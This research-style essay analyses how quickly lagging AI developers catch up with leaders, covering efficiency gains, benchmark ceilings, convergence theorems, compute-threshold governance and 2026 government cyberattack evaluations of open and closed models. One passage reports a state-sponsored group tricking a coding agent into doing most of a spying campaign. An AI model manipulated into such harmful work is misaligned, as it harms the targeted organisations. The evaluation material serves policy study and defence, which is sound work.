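Researchers can measure catch-up efficiency directly by checking whether later models reach an earlier capability level with less compute. Measuring frontier efficiency requires knowing how an older method would perform with today's compute, but developers don't train large models with outdated methods. So researchers either train small models of several sizes with the old method and extrapolate, or estimate statistically how much past progress came from compute and how much from methods.

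The Rosetta Stone paper comes closest to a direct comparison. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a gain of 6x a year (range 1–50x) for the most capable models of their time, and 9x (range 3–40x) for the models with the best methods, whether or not they were the most capable. The difference is in the expected direction, but the ranges overlap too much to show that the rates differ. The researchers left out models known to be distilled, but developers seldom disclose distillation, so the 6x may include some gains from catching up.

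The same paper estimates that the capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute rose by about 0.3 units a year, while the capability of the most capable models rose by 0.55. That would make better methods responsible for a little over half of the progress at the frontier and larger training runs for the rest. Because k is uncertain, the share from better methods could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

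In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attributed a much smaller share of progress to methods. They estimated that shared algorithmic progress made compute 7.5 times more efficient over their whole period, while compute itself grew almost 5,000-fold. A gain of 6x a year would exceed 7.5x within 14 months. They found that better techniques had the largest effects below the frontier, as one would expect if followers benefit from methods that leaders cannot use. But in both studies compute and methods improved together, so a model of the data can assign much of the gain to either.

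Existing capabilities also became cheaper to use, while the best models became more expensive to run. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell 31x a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7x a year for the lowest, so the newest capabilities became cheaper fastest. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was best on their benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year. That increase shows that people spent more to use the best model, not that its developer became less efficient. When the researchers held the running cost constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast, while progress in mathematics and programming slowed much less.

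Catch-up efficiency has therefore probably grown faster than frontier efficiency since 2023, but no study gives a reliable figure for the difference. Techniques that work better in larger training runs would reduce the difference, because they help the leader most. A direct test would be to train a model with GPT-4's methods and ten times its compute, then compare it with a current model of the same size. This would be expensive, and the resulting model would already be obsolete.

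## Do capabilities level off, so that followers converge on the leader?

If capability has a ceiling, an efficiency gain that reaches everyone equally can still bring a follower closer to the leader, because the leader has less left to gain. Many common measures of AI performance have a ceiling, including every benchmark scored from 0 to 100%. On these, a follower eventually catches up if its effective compute keeps growing, though this can take a decade or more. Other measures, such as the length of task a model can complete, have no ceiling, and on those the same gain can widen the gap. Two models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another, even when both measures come from the same tests.

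### Technical and practical ceilings

Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings, where measured performance can't rise any further, from practical ceilings, where it can still rise but the improvement no longer makes the model more useful.

Their main example is handwritten digit recognition. Researchers test it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images, of which 10,000 are for testing. In 1998 a program misread 0.8% of the test images, or 80 digits. One of the best results since then is 0.09%, or nine digits. A leader with unlimited compute can beat that result by at most nine digits. The real margin may be smaller, because at least four images in the collection are mislabelled, and a program that reads a mislabelled test image correctly is marked wrong.

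Applications often stop benefiting from better capabilities before those capabilities reach their technical limit. For example, if an application responds to a fixed list of voice commands, its developer gains nothing by improving its recognition of rare words outside that list.

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a ceiling on capabilities weakens the performance effect but leaves the access effect intact. In the earlier example, three developers have budgets of 300, 30 and 3 units, and efficiency improves tenfold in each period. Suppose that effective compute beyond 30,000 units does not improve a model. The large investor reaches that level in period 2, the secondary actor in period 3 and the individual in period 4. From then on, all three have equally good models. The large investor may still keep its customers, for instance by building its model into products they already use.

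It is harder to say how close general-purpose language models are to a ceiling. Their loss cannot fall below some minimum, but Pilz and colleagues cite 2017 work that reached such a limit only in a simplified experiment and suggested that most applications were still far from it.

### When test scores bunch together

Benchmarks are where ceilings show up most often. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models are too close to tell apart and their scores are near the highest that the test seems to allow. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

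R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five scores are within SE of each other, where SE is the difference that chance alone could easily produce, and near 0 when the scores are clearly apart. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. Saturation tended to be higher on older benchmarks and lower on those with more questions.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how one calculates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, to keep a few huge tests from dominating the results. With that treatment, scores of 90% and 88% are nearly a tie, with an index of 0.82. If all 10,000 questions counted, the index would be practically zero. When the researchers counted every question, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five.

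Scores can also bunch together before models have mastered the task. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Two models could get the same score on such a test and still differ in skill.

Using more compute per question can also stop helping. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all six models tested on HealthBench, a set of health questions, stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line tasks, the models were still improving at the largest budgets. A developer that can run ten times as much inference therefore gains an advantage on TerminalBench but almost none on HealthBench.

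Researchers replace benchmarks as they saturate, and this process has no obvious end. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), MNIST and ImageNet drove progress for years, but benchmarks now last only months, and the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new one. Followers therefore catch up with the leader on old benchmarks while the leader moves ahead on new ones.

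### A fixed budget against a growing one

The best-known argument for convergence comes from three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared developers with small budgets, whose models they call "meek", with a leader that keeps spending more. They described loss with the formula

L(C) = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

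The floor of 1.7 is the same for everyone. The other term, the avoidable loss, is the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

Suppose the leader always has ten times the follower's compute. The leader trains with 10^25 FLOP and the follower with 10^24, and then both get a 100x efficiency gain.

| | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1.904 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
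| After a shared 100x gain | 1.800 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

A 100x gain in algorithmic efficiency halves the gap in loss between the leader and the follower. That gain would take a little over four years if efficiency improved 3x a year, or two years at 10x a year. But the leader's avoidable loss is 30% lower than the follower's both before and after the gain, so the relative gap doesn't change.

Gundlach and colleagues studied a harder case for the follower, in which its budget stays at $1,000 while the leader's grows. They assumed that hardware provides 1.4x more compute per dollar each year and that algorithms make compute 2.8x more effective. Both developers benefit from these improvements. The leader also raises its spending 3.57x a year, a figure they got by dividing the past fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.4 for hardware. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9x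 a year and the leader's 14x. The gap after t years is

gap = 1070·(3.92^t·C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070·(14^t·C₀)^(−0.155)

where C₀ is the compute that both start with, about 10^20 FLOP.

| Years since the start | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

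The gap grows at first because the leader's compute pulls away quickly. It then shrinks because the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the follower still has a lot. The peak comes after

t = ln[ln(14) / ln(3.92)] / (0.155·ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The starting budget does not appear in this formula, so the leader's advantage over someone with a fixed budget peaks the same number of years after that budget was enough to train the best model of its day, whatever its size. GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so the leader's advantage over someone still spending that much would have peaked in the early to mid-2020s.

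The result is sensitive to the slope of the scaling law. With the older exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks at about nine years by the formula and about ten according to the paper. In this model, faster shared algorithmic progress also makes the gap peak sooner and at a lower level. If algorithms improved 10x a year instead of 2.8x, the gap would peak after two years, at 0.12 instead of 0.20.

The assumptions behind the table can't hold for long. By year 20 (the last row), the leader would be spending about as much on one training run as the world economy produces in a year. If the leader's spending stopped growing after year five, the gap at year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

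The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy wrote in *AI* (2026), a brief for general readers, that low-budget models "could soon match" high-budget performance. "Soon" is optimistic, because the gap takes about six more years to halve after it peaks.

Gundlach and colleagues expected faster convergence for people who only want to run a model. They assumed that a fixed price per token would pay for a model nine times larger each year. Because a larger model also needs more training text, its training compute grows with the square of its size, so a model 9x larger takes 81x the training compute. On that assumption, users with a fixed budget would soon be able to run the best model available. But Gundlach and Lynch's later study of prices found that the best models have become more expensive to run, so although a fixed price buys much better models than it used to, it doesn't necessarily buy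 the best one.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

A gap of 0.06 or 0.03 in loss means little by itself. Gundlach and colleagues translated it into the amount of text that an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5% chance of error:

tokens needed ≈ 2.65 / gap

In the tenfold example, the observer needs about 43 tokens of ordinary text to tell the two models apart before the shared gain and 88 after it. The observer would need fewer on specialised text, where the better model has a larger advantage.

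That exception matters because some skills affect very few tokens. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a model has to master the rules of arithmetic to predict the small share of text that contains elementary mathematics. The formula also implies that little improvement was possible after GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because only about 8% of the loss is still avoidable at that scale. Yet GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4. Either reducing the last few percent of loss provides much of what people want from a model, or most of the improvement came from training that the formula doesn't cover. In both cases, it is risky to infer a small gap in capability from a small gap in loss.

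Gundlach and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The gap between the two developers again starts small, grows and then disappears. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. But it peaks lower, because no model in their data scored above 80%, so the chance of five correct answers in a row could not exceed 0.8^5, or 33%. They note that a higher ceiling on scores would change the result.

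### Meek and mighty metrics

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues asked which measures of performance lead to convergence. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure P that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. A metric is meek if

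P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every starting level C₀ and every pair of growth factors with b > a > 1. Otherwise it is mighty.

They prove that every bounded metric is meek. As both developers' compute grows without limit, their scores rise towards the same maximum and the difference between them disappears. The proof's only assumption about AI is that performance never falls with more compute. It applies to MNIST, MMLU and, if a lower loss counts as a higher score, the loss formula.

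An unbounded metric can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. Suppose first that performance is the logarithm of compute. The gap is then

log(b^t·C₀) − log(a^t·C₀) = t·log(b/a)

which widens by the same amount every year. If performance is the logarithm of that logarithm, log log C, the gap settles at log(log b / log a). With the growth factors from the loss example, 14x and 3.92x, it settles at about 0.66. Any metric that grows more slowly than log log C is meek, and any that grows at least as fast is mighty, as long as its growth is regular enough. Going from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP raises log log C only from 4.05 to 4.75, so in practice a metric has to be almost flat to be meek without a ceiling.

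This boundary applies when the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. If the leader always has ρ times the follower's compute C, the boundary is log C. The performance gap is P(ρC) − P(C), which stays at log ρ when P(C) = log C and shrinks to zero when P grows more slowly than log C. The constant gap matches the earlier result that a shared gain leaves the lead unchanged on a logarithmic scale.

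| How performance grows with effective compute C | Example | Gap if the leader always has ten times the compute | Gap if the leader's compute grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a maximum | Benchmark score | Disappears | Disappears |
| As log log C | Boundary case | Disappears | Settles at a constant |
| As log C | Amodei's scale | Stays constant | Widens |
| As a power of C | Time horizon | Widens | Widens |

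In the last row, a shared efficiency gain increases the leader's absolute advantage even though compute shares stay the same. If performance is C^0.5 and the leader has ten times the compute, its model always scores about 3.2 times as high as a follower's, so the difference between their scores grows as both improve.

### The same results on two scales

Many bounded metrics have an unbounded counterpart that can be calculated from the same results. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this using error rates in an idealised model, where a task takes T tokens and fails if any of them is wrong. If l is the avoidable loss per token, the success rate is e^(−l·T), and the error rate is about l·T when errors are rare. The error rate then falls with compute as slowly as the loss does, and halving it takes about 90 times the effective compute.

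Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it is a "meek" metric, meaning one on which followers can converge on the leader. But one can also count the "nines" of reliability, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The number of nines rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and has no maximum.

Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and fails at 7% of tasks, while the follower fails at 10%. If efficiency gains then cut both error rates tenfold, to 0.7% and 1%, the gap in accuracy falls from 3 percentage points to 0.3. Someone who checks every answer would hardly notice the remaining gap, but a company that runs a million tasks without checking them would have 7,000 failures with the leader's system and 10,000 with the follower's. In this idealised model, a tenfold cut in errors takes an almost three-million-fold efficiency gain, which is more than 13 years of progress at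 3x a year.

Chess works in a similar way. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength. Engines of strength 1,000 and 100 would beat a human of strength 1 in 99.9% and 99.0% of games. If both engines became ten times stronger, they would win 99.99% and 99.9%. Fogelson and colleagues note that a budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a larger computer. But when the two engines play each other, the stronger one would win 91% of games both before and after the tenfold gain.

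Conversely, a bounded score can hide a growing problem. Models may misbehave in a smaller share of tests each year while each instance causes more harm, because more capable models can do more damage. Expected harm may have no upper limit, unlike the share of tests.

### Task success and time horizon

Fogelson and colleagues' clearest example uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

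The same curve gives two measures of a gap. One can fix the length of the task and ask how often each model succeeds, or fix the success rate and ask how long a task each model can do. Fogelson and colleagues let a leader follow the seven-month trend from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The follower starts at the same point and moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed, because it benefits from better hardware and algorithms but does not increase its spending. Their published constants give these results:

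| March of | One-hour tasks: leader succeeds | One-hour tasks: follower succeeds | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2025 | 51% | 29% | 64 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 2027 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 2029 | 98% | 80% | 123 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 2033 | almost 100% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap in success rate between leader and follower reaches about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to under three by 2033. Over the same ten years, the gap in time horizon grows from zero to about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work.

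Which gap matters depends on how people use the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so the leader's and follower's models eventually serve her equally well. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can do reasonably reliably, and for him the leader's model keeps getting further ahead.

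Fogelson and colleagues call these numbers stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the leading models have already improved faster. Kwa and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a time horizon of about 110 minutes, compared with about 70 on the trend line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. A faster trend would bring forward both the peak and the convergence on one-hour tasks, if the follower sped up in proportion.

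The time horizon is also an uneven scale of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold lead in time horizon can therefore represent quite different leads in ability, depending on where it falls on the scale.

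The horizon also shrinks when people need more reliable work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%. Models would reach an 80% success rate on a task about 14 months after reaching 50%.

### How far the convergence argument reaches

The 2025 argument assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, so they have less left to learn as they approach the limit of how well it can be predicted. Gundlach and colleagues were uncertain whether this argument holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a score, or for training on data that models generate themselves. Such training can teach skills beyond imitating people, so the limit on text prediction may not apply to it. This is a serious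 limitation, because developers have put more of their effort into such training since 2024. The later theorem doesn't depend on human text, but it applies only where the measure that matters is bounded, and it is unclear whether that is true for reinforcement learning.

Convergence also requires the follower's effective compute to keep growing. Leaders may slow that growth by keeping some methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues reply that their result still holds in the long run if some progress reaches everyone. That is mathematically correct, but if only a little progress is shared, convergence could take too long to matter in practice.

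Their theorem gives no date for convergence. A follower that starts level with the leader falls behind before it catches up, and the gap peaks later and higher on longer tasks. With the constants behind the table, the gap peaks at 10 points around the start of 2025 on four-minute tasks, and at 47 points in late 2027 on four-hour tasks. In March 2033, the gap has almost disappeared on one-hour tasks, but it is still 8 points on four-hour tasks and 38 points on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. If people give models longer tasks as the models improve, the leader may keep a large advantage on the tasks people care about, even as its advantage on each particular task disappears.

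## When does reaching a fixed capability matter more than being behind?

Some goals only require a fixed level of capability. A model that can do a bookkeeper's job, find a given class of software flaw or guide a novice through building a weapon has that use even if a rival's model is better. Efficiency gains help followers a great deal with such goals, because the compute needed keeps falling until it fits a small budget. Other goals require beating an opponent who is also improving, and an efficiency gain that both sides share leaves the follower as likely to lose as before. Cyberattack, the best-measured case, involves both kinds of goal. In July 2026 an open-weight model completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before April, but no one was defending the simulated network.

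### How a threshold comes within a fixed budget

A threshold is a level of capability where most of the benefit or harm occurs once a model reaches it. Unlike a ceiling on performance, it doesn't prevent capability from rising further. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably reproducing a software vulnerability and automating a phishing campaign. They argue that once a model can do these things, further improvement may matter much less.

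Suppose a capability takes K FLOP to train today, and a developer can afford B. If the compute needed falls by a factor of c each year and the budget stays the same, the developer reaches the threshold after

t = ln(K/B) / ln c

years. This is the earlier formula for the time lag, with the threshold K in place of the leader's compute, so a developer with a hundredth of what the capability takes waits 4.2 years at 3x a year. The leader's compute does not appear in the formula, so the leader can train a model a hundred times larger in the meantime without moving the date. It may even bring the date forward by getting to a capability early, because catch-up efficiency starts to count only when someone has reached the capability.

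Pilz and colleagues note that small language models can barely write a coherent sentence, while larger ones write well enough to power a chatbot. The first developers to pass that point have the market to themselves until efficiency gains let others in. They add, however, that most thresholds are gradual, and that coherent writing came through rapid but continuous improvement. K is therefore rarely a single number. One model may manage a task once in ten attempts, a later one half the time, and a third almost always, and people can reasonably disagree about which of them has the capability.

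Some capabilities needed little compute from the start. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar specialised models could help someone design a biological weapon. A compute leader has almost no head start on a capability that needs so little compute.

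### Rules that apply above a set amount of compute

Capability thresholds cause trouble for any rule that uses training compute to decide which models are dangerous. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, describes how governments could restrain AI development if they thought it necessary. They would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as factories produce them. The plan works only if dangerous models need large clusters to train and every model that can be trained below the limit is harmless.

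Efficiency gains erode both conditions. Suppose governments set the limit at 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 exceeded. To keep blocking the same capability, they would have to lower the limit as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability falls. If it fell 3x a year, the limit after four years would be about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what was used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If it fell 10x a year, the limit would be 10^21 FLOP.

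In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and he thinks this kind of governance would then probably be infeasible. A card that performs 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall to that level after about seven years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, three and a half years at 10x, and two at 60x. These dates are rough, and the shorter ones are doubtful, since the fastest estimates rest on about two years of data and a single card may not have enough memory.

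A fixed limit would still be of some use. Pilz and colleagues expect new capabilities to appear first in the largest training runs, so the limit would continue to cover the developers most likely to discover them. It would not contain a capability that is already a few years old. Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict research that makes training more efficient, and suggests regular interviews with researchers as one way to check compliance. These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and they would achieve little if AI models could do the research themselves.

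Limits on training also stop being effective once a dangerous model exists. Barnett estimates that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. He therefore argues for acting early, though he concedes that nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. The weakness of this position is that a government would have to restrict research to stay below a threshold without knowing where it lies.

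### The cyberattack tests of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured when models pass one such threshold. Its test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must take full control of it. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was second, also finishing in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten.

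All of these were closed models, which people can use only through the developer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It estimated the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

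The lag depended on the test. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI has fewer attack simulations than short tasks and treats them as weaker evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately assessed GLM-5.2 and also found a four-month lag, placing its cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6.

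Neither of the two Chinese models finished the simulated attack. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it about a week later. The table shows its results, from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), beside the earlier ones.

| Model | Parameters | Date | Attempts finished, out of 10 | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
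| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| Strongest closed models tested by July 2026 | Closed | – | 6 to 7 | 28.5 |

How far Kimi K3 lagged depends on what counts as reaching the capability. If finishing once counts, it trailed Mythos Preview by 100 days. By the average step it reached, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the strongest closed models reached the most severe level of attack on 20 and Kimi K3 on none, so by that measure it had not yet reached the capability. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, since a model with a true success rate of 1% or 40% could produce it.

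In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) interpret the result as showing that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. That is a fair reading of the simulation. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the model's parameters, so others can run it on their own machines, where Moonshot cannot monitor or withdraw it. Such models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

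These tests measure time, not training compute, so they can't show how much of the catching up came from better algorithms, more chips or training on the outputs of stronger models. AISI also warned that its July comparison did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. It planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other two, but the publication list on its blog included no such result in late October 2026.

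### When the opponent improves too

The simulated network has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Real defenders can also use better AI, and when they do, an attacker's absolute skill matters less than its skill relative to theirs.

Board games show this most clearly, because researchers can measure strength exactly. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, in which the difference Δ between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins:

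P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The models learned only by playing against themselves. Between random and perfect play, the rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If the leader has ρ times the follower's compute, then

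Δ = 500·log₁₀(ρ)

and a shared efficiency gain cancels out, as it did on Amodei's scale. By this formula, a player with twice the compute wins about 70% of games (Jones rounds this to two-thirds), and one with ten times the compute wins about 95%. Those percentages are the same whether both sides train with today's methods or with methods a hundred times better.

Jones offers a simple model of why only the ratio of the players' compute matters. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, however many draws there are in total. Jones thought the model's resemblance to his results might be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, but all these results come from games with fixed rules and a clear winner. No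 one has established such a law for lawsuits, financial markets or network security.

In the board game Hex, extra compute stops giving an advantage once both players are perfect. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones's best models reached perfect play after a little under three hours of training on one graphics card. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a sevenfold efficiency gain lets a developer on a fixed budget master a board one size larger. Chess and Go are much harder, and the best programs may have a long way to go before extra compute stops helping. But human players hardly improve, so beating a chess grandmaster is a nearly fixed threshold, and even a phone can now do it.

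A follower can also make up for less training by using more compute during play. In Jones's board-game experiments, ten times the training compute was worth about 15 times the compute used to search for moves, up to a point. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could therefore play as well by searching about 15 times as much. This might be worthwhile for one important match, but it would be far too expensive for a million ordinary ones, and the leader can usually search more too.

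Contests also make small differences valuable. Fogelson and colleagues describe a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. Even if every model approaches the same maximum score, the one with more compute may stay slightly ahead and win every time. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can bring in all the profit. If luck affects the outcome, though, near-equal models win about equally often.

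### Using a head start for defence

The leader reaches a dangerous capability first, so it could use the time before others catch up to prepare. How much this helps depends on the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as how much each side must invest, relative to the other, to win.

In cybersecurity, the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, because an owner who finds a flaw first can repair it. Anthropic accompanied Mythos Preview with an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities*. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in their own systems.

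But a flaw stays open until someone repairs it. An organisation that took six months to repair flaws would have finished just within the lag that AISI measured for most of 2025, but may be too slow with a lag of four to seven months. Faster progress shortens this lag, so defenders can run out of time even if the leader keeps its full advantage in a direct contest. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI models already find weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. Most successful break-ins still rely on basic failings such as outdated software.

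Researchers disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The usual argument that it favours attackers is that they need only one way in, can fail many times and don't have to keep anything running, while a hospital may take a long time to update its systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested this by having AI agents attack and defend in a live competition. When a successful defence also required keeping the service available, there was no statistically significant difference between the two sides. That weakens the claim that attackers will inevitably win, but both sides had the same agents and worked under the same constraints, unlike a small hospital and a criminal group.

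A better model may be less useful for defense in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI could increase it. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In such a field the leader's better model gives little protection, so when others reach the threshold matters more than how far ahead the leader is by then.

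Attackers and defenders can also depend on the leader's own models. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into doing most of the work of a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The group did not have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly tell which users were foreign and shut the models off for everyone, so businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning.

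There is little sign so far that crossing a threshold on a test leads directly to disaster. Epoch AI reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could restrict how people used it.

### Which goals have thresholds

Reaching a fixed capability generally matters more than being behind when no one will respond to the model's success by making the task harder. Invoice processing is one example, since a competitor's better model has no effect on the invoices. Being behind matters more in trading, where competitors with better models make the market harder to beat.

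| Goal | Kind | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a routine job to a set standard | Threshold | Customers come to expect more |
| Beating a human at chess | Threshold | Nothing likely |
| Breaking into a network with known, unrepaired flaws | Threshold | The owner repairs them |
| Breaking into a network whose owner uses leading AI models | Contest | One side stops improving |
| Making a known toxin or pathogen | Threshold | Better control of materials; treatments limit the harm, not the making |
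| Trading, lawsuits, contracts for the best model | Contest | Luck, or a point where more skill stops helping |

A follower that has reached the threshold still has fewer chips than the leader to run its model on, so it can't use the capability at the same scale. Fogelson and colleagues note that the number of targets someone can attack has no obvious upper limit. A group that can run a thousand copies of a model can therefore do much more damage than a group that can run only ten copies of an equally good one.

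The distinction also affects what a government can expect from limiting a rival's chips. In a contest, cutting the rival's compute to a tenth lowers its chance of winning for as long as the cut lasts. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that such controls only delay a rival trying to reach a threshold. If the rival's compute then stays constant and efficiency improves 3x a year, a tenfold cut delays it by about two years.

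## How quickly do efficiency techniques spread to followers?

The calculations so far mostly assume that every developer gets the same methods at the same time. In practice, whoever invents a technique uses it first, and others get it later from papers, published models and departing employees, or by rebuilding it once they know it works. This has taken anything from a few weeks to more than a year. The delay adds to the leader's advantage in compute, and adds more when progress is fast. Techniques also spread from followers to the leader, so the spread of methods favours followers less than it may seem.

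### What a delay costs

Let algorithmic efficiency grow by a factor of g each year. The leader adopts each new technique at once and the follower adopts it τ years later. The follower's efficiency today is then what the leader's was τ years ago, which is lower by a factor of g^τ. The ratio of effective compute becomes

E_L / E_F = ρ·g^τ

The table shows this ratio for a leader with ten times the follower's compute.

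| Delay in getting techniques | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 2.5 months | 13 | 16 |
| 6 months | 17 | 32 |
| 1 year | 30 | 100 |

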